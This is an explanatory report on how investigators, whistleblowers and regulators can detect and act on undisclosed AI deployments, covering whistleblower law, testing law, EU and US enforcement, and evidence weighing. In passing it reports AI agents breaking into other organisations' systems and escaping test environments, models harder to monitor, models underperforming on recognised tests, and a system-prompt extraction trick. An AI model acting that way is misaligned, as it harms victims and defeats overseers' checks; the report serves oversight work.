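No US federal law specifically protects private-sector AI employees who warn of dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect them if the danger to public health, public safety or national security is "substantial and specific". Under the bill, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Employment contracts could not waive these rights.

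In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, saw the amendment as the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. A new Congress sits in January, with Democrats taking over the majority, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

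Insiders who disclose trade secrets have some federal protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing made under seal. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

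The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or foreign regulators, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files. It also doesn't clearly cover a report of a legal internal deployment, because the person must suspect a violation. Even when the immunity applies, it may fail to end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because it did not yet have the facts supporting immunity.

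### Whether the protection is too narrow

Critics object most to the definition of a covered employee. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* calls it unprecedented and says it sets a high bar. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to the few who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer deciding whether to call the Attorney General can't know which reading a court will choose.

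Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The legislature removed their coverage in late amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Critics say the 50-person threshold requires a calculation nobody can make for a new technology. LawAI points out that New York's general law protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

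The argument for narrow rules is that people responsible for managing a risk are best placed to judge it, so their reports will be better informed. LawAI lists this as an advantage of the definition. A narrow rule also limits how many people can lawfully take sensitive security details outside the company, and keeps speculative warnings from overwhelming a small state office.

These arguments are reasonable for forecasts of catastrophe, which take expertise to assess, but much weaker for undisclosed deployments. The people who know that a model is in use may be infrastructure engineers, product staff or contractors, and they need no expertise in catastrophic risk to report its name and start date. The federal bill's standard would be easier for them to meet. Federal law has long applied that standard to government employees, and according to Sayidali and colleagues the courts have not required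 a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

### Equity and non-disparagement agreements

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections.

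He was among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the June 2024 open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because many of the risks did not yet involve illegal conduct.

SB 53 now forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, including reporting a suspected violation of law to the authorities. It does not explicitly give departing employees a right to criticise the company in a newspaper.

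### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

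Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, saying that its handling of their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no details of the violations.

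Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Koch and two other advocates argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals prove voluntary oversight doesn't work.

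The public evidence can't settle this dispute. The researchers' accounts are specific but come from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI's is too vague to test. SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but outside evaluators such as METR aren't among them, so a developer could discipline an employee for telling an evaluator about an undisclosed model unless the disclosure is protected on some other ground.

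Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who saw them may be less willing to talk.

### Checking a report

An investigator should begin by splitting the report into separate claims. "The company has been secretly using a new model since March without a safety review" contains at least four: the model exists, staff use it, they began in March, and nobody reviewed it. An engineer may know the first two from daily work but be guessing about the last, since a review could have taken place without the engineer hearing of it. Few employees will know what the company has told the state, because those filings are confidential.

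For each claim, the investigator should ask whether the source saw it, heard it from someone or inferred it. If the source heard it, the investigator should then try to reach the person who saw it. To check Kokotajlo's account of the missing approval, an investigator would have needed to speak to a member of the joint safety board or someone who had read its records.

Documents help, but even a genuine one can mislead. A launch plan, for example, shows what a team intended, and the team may have cancelled the launch. Investigators can check whether the dates, job titles and project names fit other evidence, and whether the source can show the file where it is stored instead of sending a copy. Documents are easy to fabricate, so a convincing layout is almost no evidence that one is genuine.

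A second report confirms an insider's claim only if it is independent. Three employees who read the same message from one manager are one source for what the message claimed. A customer, a supplier or a former contractor is more likely to have learned of the deployment separately.

Outside measurements can confirm some details of an insider's report, but they can't confirm that a safety review didn't happen. If an insider says a provider replaced the model at a public endpoint on 3 March, log probabilities recorded that week should show a shift. If the insider says a new building began work in June, archived satellite images may show its fans turning.

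A source's motive is a reason to look for more evidence, but not to reject the claim. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a competitor's friend may want to cause trouble. An employee with shares can gain by exaggerating, since a rumour of a very powerful unreleased model may raise the company's value. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million suggests that he was sincere, but sincere people can repeat false rumours.

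The investigator should question the company last, and the question should be narrow enough that a denial is informative, such as "Did anyone outside the research team use this model before 1 June?" Even a specific answer can be wrong, as Microsoft's denial shows. The investigator should keep the exact wording of the company's answer, because a false public statement may itself break the law.

### Protecting the source

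Every detail in a report reduces the number of people who could have supplied it. If 400 employees know that a model exists but only six know its launch date, publishing the date narrows the possible sources to those six. The investigator can ask the source how many people know each fact and publish only the widely known ones. Questions to the company need the same care, because they also reveal what the investigator knows.

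Publishing an exact copy of a file can identify the source, because companies log who opens a document and may give each recipient a slightly different version. Sources should not use work devices or accounts. Investigators should not ask sources to collect more files, because a source who takes extra material can lose legal protection and the investigator may be sued.

A promise of confidentiality also has legal limits. California's constitution protects journalists from contempt for refusing to name a source, but in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury. A regulator can keep a source's name confidential only as far as the law allows, so the source should know what the law protects before giving a name.

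### What silence proves

The absence of insider reports is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, particularly if few people know. If each person who knows has the same independent chance of speaking, then:

Chance of silence = (1 − chance that one person speaks) ^ number who know

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden deployment has an independent 1% chance of speaking out within a year. If 20 people know, the chance that none of them speaks is 0.99^20, or about 82%. An investigator who initially thought a hidden deployment was 30% likely should lower that estimate only to about 26% after a silent year. If 500 people would know, the chance of silence is 0.7%, and a silent year should lower the estimate to about 0.3%.

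The second result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, which nobody has measured. If each person's chance of speaking up is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that all 500 stay silent, and their silence would lower the suspicion only to about 21%. People's decisions also aren't independent, because the same contracts, share prices and dismissals affect everyone at the company. Several OpenAI employees believed that GPT-4 was running in India, and the public heard nothing for at least 17 months.

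Employees may have reported a problem even if no report is public, because the company's own process, the Attorney General's hotline and the EU tool all keep individual reports private. California's first yearly total would count only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General had reviewed, so even a total of zero would leave out staff who reported to the EU or a manager, or who told nobody.

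## Legal limits on outside testing and legal powers to compel disclosure

Outside testers are not bound by an employee's duty of confidentiality, but they must accept the provider's terms of service to query a commercial model, and computer-misuse law also applies to them. These rules limit what testers can do on their own. Only an authority with legal powers can compel a developer to show its documents or weights, and those powers are much stronger in the EU than in the United States or the UK.

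### What the terms of service restrict

None of the leading developers bans testing outright, but several of their standard terms affect it. The table describes the versions in force in 2025. Companies revise their terms often, so a tester should save a copy of them on the day of each test.

| Subject | Terms in 2025 | Tests at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use | OpenAI barred automatic extraction of output from its consumer products. Anthropic barred bots and scripts except through an API key | Scripted monitoring of the ChatGPT or Claude apps |
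| Reverse engineering | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barred it | Extracting a system prompt, inferring weights, arguably fingerprinting |
| Competing models | All three barred using their services or outputs to build them | Training comparison models on a service's answers |
| Benchmarking | Amazon's and Google's cloud terms allowed publication if others could repeat the test and the company could benchmark the tester's products in return | Publishing comparisons of models served through those clouds |

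Hourly log-probability checks through a paid API carry little legal risk, because an API exists to receive automated requests. Tests that uncover hidden components are riskier. For example, DEJAN's analysts obtained Ox Alpha's system prompt by asking the model to count words, and a provider could call that reverse engineering.

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing performance assessments. The Act does not excuse a breach of other contract terms.

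A tester who breaches a provider's terms of service usually loses the account. A provider that sues has to prove a loss, and a few dollars' worth of queries causes almost none. Collecting data on a large scale is riskier. The analytics firm hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won a ruling under computer-crime law in 2022, but then lost on LinkedIn's breach-of-contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

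### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. For years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms violated the Act.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal district court concluded that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers faced no risk of prosecution under it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

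The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a number plate in exchange for money, using a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of the computer, whatever their purpose. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count or a contract can also close off part of a system.

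A tester who sends prompts through a valid account is therefore unlikely to break the Act. The risk rises after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found Power Ventures liable because it kept collecting data after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension is in a similar position.

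Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a model has changed. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, although the company would need to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Copyright law can also limit outside testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical controls on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but in October 2024 refused one for AI trustworthiness research, meaning tests for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office had advised that an exemption would not remove the researchers' main obstacles, such as account suspensions, because these came from the providers' own rules and not from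 section 1201. The refusal matters mainly to testers who defeat a safeguard, since ordinary prompts bypass nothing. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

### The EU and the UK

EU law is more favourable to testers. A 2013 directive makes unauthorised access to a computer system a crime if the person bypasses a security measure, and its recitals state that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution. A 2009 directive lets a lawful user of a program observe and test it to learn how it works, whatever the contract says. This right belongs to people entitled to use a copy of the program, which API customers never receive, so it may not protect testers who only have API access.

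The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter as written. It covers anyone who knowingly seeks unauthorised access to a program or data, even without getting past a security measure, and it has no public-interest defence for research. It is unsettled whether terms of service that ban automated use make an automated query unauthorised. In December 2025 ministers said they were considering a defence for security researchers.

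### Suspensions, threats and the proposed safe harbour

Providers have so far relied on suspensions and warnings more than lawsuits. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen in 2023 after he showed that its model could reproduce film stills. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI could expect that exception as a large rival with its own lawyers, while a student with a suspended account may get only an automatic reply.

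*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows a published disclosure policy, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. For the second promise, independent reviewers or an appeals process would decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed a supporting letter.

The second promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, would matter most for detecting unannounced changes, because a suspension ends a monitoring record that may have taken months to build. The objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Independent review would partly address this, but reviewers take time and must be paid.

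No leading developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal by December 2026. Several protect security researchers who report bugs, and in January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published standard wording that extends such protection to AI testing.

The EU's code of practice gives independent evaluators a limited safe harbour. Companies that signed its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or publications. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days, and must not disrupt the service or misuse personal data. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed.

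This promise protects evaluators the developer has accepted under its own criteria, but probably not a stranger with the kind of ordinary paid account that unannounced tests need.

### What the EU can demand

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It still starts with an informal "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

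*Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without first finding the documents inadequate. It can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

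The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows this access to include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own staff can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of its tests. An inspector who has the weights and whose queries are not logged largely avoids the risk that the developer recognises the test.

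Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the rules, ignoring a request, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model. None of these articles lets officials enter a company's premises by force.

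The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on first examination. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected to the draft in April, arguing that the Act allows such orders only against AI systems, not the models underneath them, and that developers would get no chance to be heard. The Commission kept the power anyway. The Act does let the Commission request a model's withdrawal, which weakens the objection, but a request is different from an order issued before any investigation. The dispute will probably reach a court the first time the Commission uses the power.

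### Who can start an investigation

The AI Office can act on its own initiative or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024). Firms that build products on a model can also complain about its developer.

The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert must give the facts and reasons, and may include information the panel gathered itself. An alert lets the Commission use its powers but doesn't oblige it to. The panel needs at least a simple majority to send an alert, according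 to its rules on EUR-Lex, which would mean 31 votes if all 60 members count. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf.

### How the EU has used its powers

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

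In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has so far sent only requests for information and is assessing the replies.

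Those cases may decide whether EU powers cover internal deployments at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies could still have failed to assess risk during internal research. That reading is easier to defend if the developer later sold the model, or a closely related one, in the EU. For a model that never leaves the company, the exemption is a serious obstacle to enforcement, and a developer can easily describe a deployment as research.

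Staffing is another limit. Christoph, writing before enforcement began, called the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and cited a recommendation from the campaign group Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In November, the group co-wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, noting that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and asking the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

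### Powers in the United States and the UK

| Authority | What it can compel | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model | Binding |
| California Attorney General | Documents and written answers by subpoena; more through a lawsuit | Only through a court case |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries from developers | None |
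| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Ownership statements, risk summaries and incident reports; subpoenas from the Attorney General | Only through a court case |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Special reports, documents and testimony on business practices | No routine testing power |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Voluntary |

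SB 53 gives California no power to run its own tests on a model. To investigate suspected violations, the Attorney General relies on older, general powers, which allow subpoenas without a judge's prior approval. If a company refuses to comply, the state must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Once the state sues, as it did against OpenAI in November 2026, the ordinary rules for gathering evidence let it demand internal records and ask to inspect and test electronic material.

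The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect a particular violation. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to ask about chatbots that act as companions. It could use the same power to ask what a company tells customers about model changes. But its remit is competition and consumer protection, so the power would be a poor fit for investigating an undisclosed internal model that no customer uses, unless the company had made misleading statements about it.

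The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute employ people who can evaluate advanced models, but they depend on agreements with developers. They often test models before release, which private researchers can't do. A developer can decline testing or limit what the institutes see, so voluntary testing is least useful for finding a model that a company wants to hide.

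A Senate bill introduced on 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### A worked referral

Suppose a researcher monitors a model that a large American developer sells worldwide, including in the EU. The model is above California's 10^26 threshold. On 3 November its log probabilities shift, and a retest the next day gives the same result. The researcher then reruns a private set of 300 hacking questions that the model answered in October. Its score has risen from 120 to 150, with 45 answers changing from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. McNemar's test gives a z of 30 ÷ √60, or 3.87, which chance would produce about once in 9,000 trials.

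The developer's published safety framework treats a modification as substantial if it raises hacking scores by five percentage points. The researcher measured a ten-point rise, but the developer has published no new transparency report. These facts are reasonable grounds for suspicion but do not prove a violation, because the framework refers to the developer's own tests, which may have shown a rise of only three points.

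The researcher may publish the dates, the method, both scores, the relevant line of the framework and the absence of a new report, because others can check these facts. The researcher should not write that the company broke the law, and it is better to withhold the questions and any working attack code. If the new ability looks dangerous, the researcher should tell the developer and one of the government institutes before telling the public.

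The company should get a chance to reply before the article is published, and a week is usually enough. If it threatens to sue over the article, a California statute lets defendants ask a court early in the case to strike out weak claims about speech on public issues, and recover their legal fees. An EU directive that member states had to implement by May 2026 offers narrower protection in cross-border cases.

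The EU AI Office's public complaint tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers, as the European Commission explains on the tool's page. The whistleblower tool is for insiders. A separate channel covers these breaches but is open only to firms that build an AI system on the model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint must explain why the firm qualifies and give enough information to assess the breach, and it can't be anonymous.

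The researcher can therefore pass the evidence to a company that uses the model in its product. That company has its own interest in the evidence, because Article 53 requires developers to give it documentation and keep that documentation up to date. The researcher can also write to the AI Office or approach members of the scientific panel, but neither has to respond.

**What the AI Office can do next.**

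1. It can raise the change in a compliance dialogue, or go straight to a formal request for the model's version history, the test results from before and after 3 November, and the record of the decision not to report.
2. If the answers leave the question open, it can demand access to both versions of the model and run its own tests.
3. If it finds a breach, it sends the developer preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.
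4. It can then impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

A developer with $20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose it, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

In California, the researcher can send the same file to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Attorney General's staff can compare the evidence with the developer's published framework and reports, then subpoena its test results and its reasons for deciding that the change was not substantial. The public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a higher test score doesn't qualify as one.

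Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and a false statement about compliance with the framework would count as a separate violation. Waiting to see how the EU case develops is risky because California's general deadline for suits to recover statutory penalties is only one year.

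## Weighing the evidence and deciding when to act

Before approaching a regulator or the public, an investigator should estimate how likely the suspicion is to be true. That likelihood depends on how common unreported deployments and capability changes are, how often each test errs, and whether the tests err for the same reasons.

### What one positive result is worth

Suppose a regulator screens the electricity records of 10,000 large sites, and 200 of them (2%) contain an undeclared AI data centre. The screen flags 90% of the sites with undeclared data centres and 5% of the other sites. It therefore flags 180 sites correctly and 490 wrongly, so a flagged site has only a 27% chance of containing an undeclared data centre.

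The regulator then searches sales records to see who has bought AI servers. Suppose this check detects 60% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Among the 670 sites already flagged, it flags 108 hidden data centres and 24 or 25 innocent sites. A site flagged by both checks has an 82% chance of being a hidden data centre. If the sales check does not flag a site, the chance is still 13%, because the check misses 40% of hidden data centres.

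The same calculation is quicker with likelihood ratios. A test's likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 18 for the electricity records and 12 for the sales records:

Odds after both tests = odds before × 18 × 12

The odds before testing are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 216 gives about 4.4 to 1, which is 82%.

The conclusion depends as much on the share of sites that are hiding something as on the tests. The two results would raise the chance that the tested site is hiding something to 52% if only 0.5% of sites were doing so, and to 96% if 10% were. Nobody knows the true share for undeclared AI work, so an investigator should repeat the calculation with a low and a high guess.

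False-alarm rates can be just as uncertain. Parshall screens for buildings whose electricity use hardly varies, and counts about 492,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 50 kW. In a national computer model of buildings, only seven or eight of these have such a steady load. In a sample of 796 real buildings, six did, which would mean about 3,700 nationwide. A secret training run on 20,000 H100s, split into groups of 32, would need 625 sites of about 52 kW each. If the screen flagged all 625, they would make up 99% of flagged buildings using the model's estimate of false alarms, but only 14% using the sample's.

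### When two signals share a cause

Suppose the regulator uses thermal images instead of sales records, with the same 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. Cryptocurrency mines give off heat and draw steady power, so they can trigger both the thermal check and the electricity screen. If mines account for half of the electricity screen's 490 false alarms, and the thermal check flags all of them, at least 245 false alarms remain alongside the 108 hidden data centres. The chance that a flagged site is a hidden data centre rises from 27% to at most 31%.

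*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how AI produces false positives in science, explains that investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent both when the suspicion is true and when it is false. They can check independence in the second case by testing two detection methods on known innocent cases. If the methods are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 2.5 innocent cases in 1,000 should trigger both. If 25 do, the methods share half their false alarms.

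Repeated runs of one test can also share the same errors. The method Kimpson and colleagues use to combine a day's power readings assumes that false alarms in different five-minute windows are independent. They warn that background load at a real site could persist for weeks and make the errors correlated. A nightly batch job, for example, would then raise the same false alarm every night.

Some pairs of methods are close to independent:

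- **Electricity records and chip sales.** A cold store has a steady load but no reason to buy AI servers.
- **Satellite images and an insider's report.** A misread cooling tower doesn't start a rumour among staff, unless the source learned of the site from published images.
- **Log probabilities and an insider's dated account of an update.** A server fault could shift the probabilities, but it wouldn't make an employee describe a planned release.

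Two signals that agree are weaker evidence when they share a cause or one relies on the other. An unusual system prompt can make two text-based tests of the same endpoint both fail. A faulty server can shift log probabilities and lower a capability score on the same day, which wrongly suggests a new model. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity at a site often relies on its own estimate of which chips the owner holds, so agreement between the two confirms little.

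Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", but two of them, whistleblowing and staff interviews, would both fail if only a few loyal people knew about the hidden activity. Their argument that methods can reinforce each other is stronger. For example, a company that hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater has to hire specialist contractors, who may reveal it.

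### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Analysts can combine sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. After comparing them, Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

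The highest of the six estimates is 37% above the lowest. That is a narrow range, since a single estimate of IT power made with Epoch AI's methods has about a one in five chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.4. The chosen figure is near the bottom of the range, well below the midpoint of 164.5 MW, so the analysts did not simply average the estimates.

The six estimates probably aren't all independent. Crusoe, the company building the site, published both a power capacity and a chip count in its 2024 impact report, so a mistake in that report could affect both a reported capacity and a chip-based estimate. Estimates that start from IT power also assume a ratio of total power to IT power, and an error in that ratio would move them all in the same direction. The substations, cooling units and gas turbines visible in satellite images are a better check on Crusoe's report because they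 don't depend on it.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it can establish | Smallest case it catches | Main false alarm | Cheapest way it fails | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | A data centre's existence, dates and rough power | About 10 MW | Data centre used for other work | Chips spread over small sites | None |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | About 26 kW (16 H100s) on its own meter | Cold stores, cryptocurrency mines | Sharing a larger customer's meter | Utility |
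| Fast power meter | A training cycle | Run using a fifth of a site's variable load, in simulation | Other work with a regular cycle | Battery that smooths the load | Utility or site operator |
| Chip accounting | Capacity with no known owner | About a million H100-equivalents | Bookkeeping errors | Rented chips | None for estimates; chip makers and cloud companies for details |
| API monitoring | That a model's outputs changed, and when | Removal of one weight in 1,024 | New server software or hardware | Stored answers to recognised prompts | None |
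| Model identification | Whether a service runs the advertised model | About 10% of answers replaced | Unusual settings or hidden prompts | Genuine model used only for recognised tests | None |
| Provenance tests | Whether one model was built from another | Copy that has had long further training | Shared training data, in query tests | Distillation, which copies no weights | None if the weights are public |
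| Capability tests | Rise or fall in a skill | 5 points, with about 470 repeated questions | Changed test setup, new refusals | Model that underperforms on recognised tests | None |
| Traces of incidents | What an undisclosed model did | One intrusion | Another developer's agents | Deleted logs | Victims, or operators of public logs |
| Insider reports | Who uses a model, and which reviews took place | Deployment known to a few people | Rumour | Silence | An insider |

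The figure for electricity records applies only to a site with its own meter. Parshall assumes that a hidden group of chips could escape notice behind a host whose average load is at least five times the group's, and that finding such groups would take physical inspections. In many scenarios, the number of inspections needed is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year.

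### The cost of a false accusation

For more than a decade, officials in Sacramento, California, acted on a single signal. The municipal utility searched customers' electricity data for signs of cannabis growing and passed the results to police. Parshall cites the scheme as evidence that utilities can find small hidden loads, since it flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what 16 H100s draw.

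The utility sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to the magazine Reason. One led sheriff's deputies to the home of Alfonso Nguyen, who has a spinal injury and charges an electric wheelchair there. They accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen* (2025), he says that a few years earlier deputies had pushed their way in without a warrant, searched the house and found nothing. A judge has since ordered the scheme to end because it broke a state privacy law, according to the digital rights group EFF, which represented Nguyen.

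A company that faces a false accusation can lose customers and spend months answering it. The accuser loses credibility, which makes a later, correct warning easier to dismiss. Accusations made without giving an error rate can remain unresolved, as with the claim that Huawei built its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen.

Delay also has drawbacks. A month of checking takes up a third of a three-month training run. A provider may retire the old version of a model, and then nobody can retest it. If agents are breaking into other organisations' systems, each week of private discussion leaves more victims unwarned.

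### A ladder of responses

Engineers who design detectors have a standard rule for balancing these costs. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), a paper on radio signals, sets it out. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to act when:

Likelihood ratio ≥ (chance of innocence × cost of acting wrongly) ÷ (chance of guilt × cost of missing a real case)

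The table applies the rule to five responses, with a starting chance of 2%. The costs are invented and scaled so that missing a real case is 1.

| Response | Cost of acting wrongly | Likelihood ratio needed | Equivalent chance that the suspicion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Almost 0 | Any alarm | Any alarm |
| Seek a second kind of evidence | 0.05 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Ask the developer privately | 0.2 | 9.8 | 17% |
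| Notify the authority | 2 | 98 | 67% |
| Publish the accusation | 9 | 441 | 90% |

With these losses, the electricity screen alone, which has a ratio of 18, justifies a private question to the developer. Adding the sales records raises the ratio to 216, which is enough to notify the authority but not to publish an accusation. Adding the thermal images instead raises it to only about 22, so the investigator should still do no more than ask the developer. If the loss from missing a real case were ten times as large, a 17% chance that the case is real would be enough to notify the authority.

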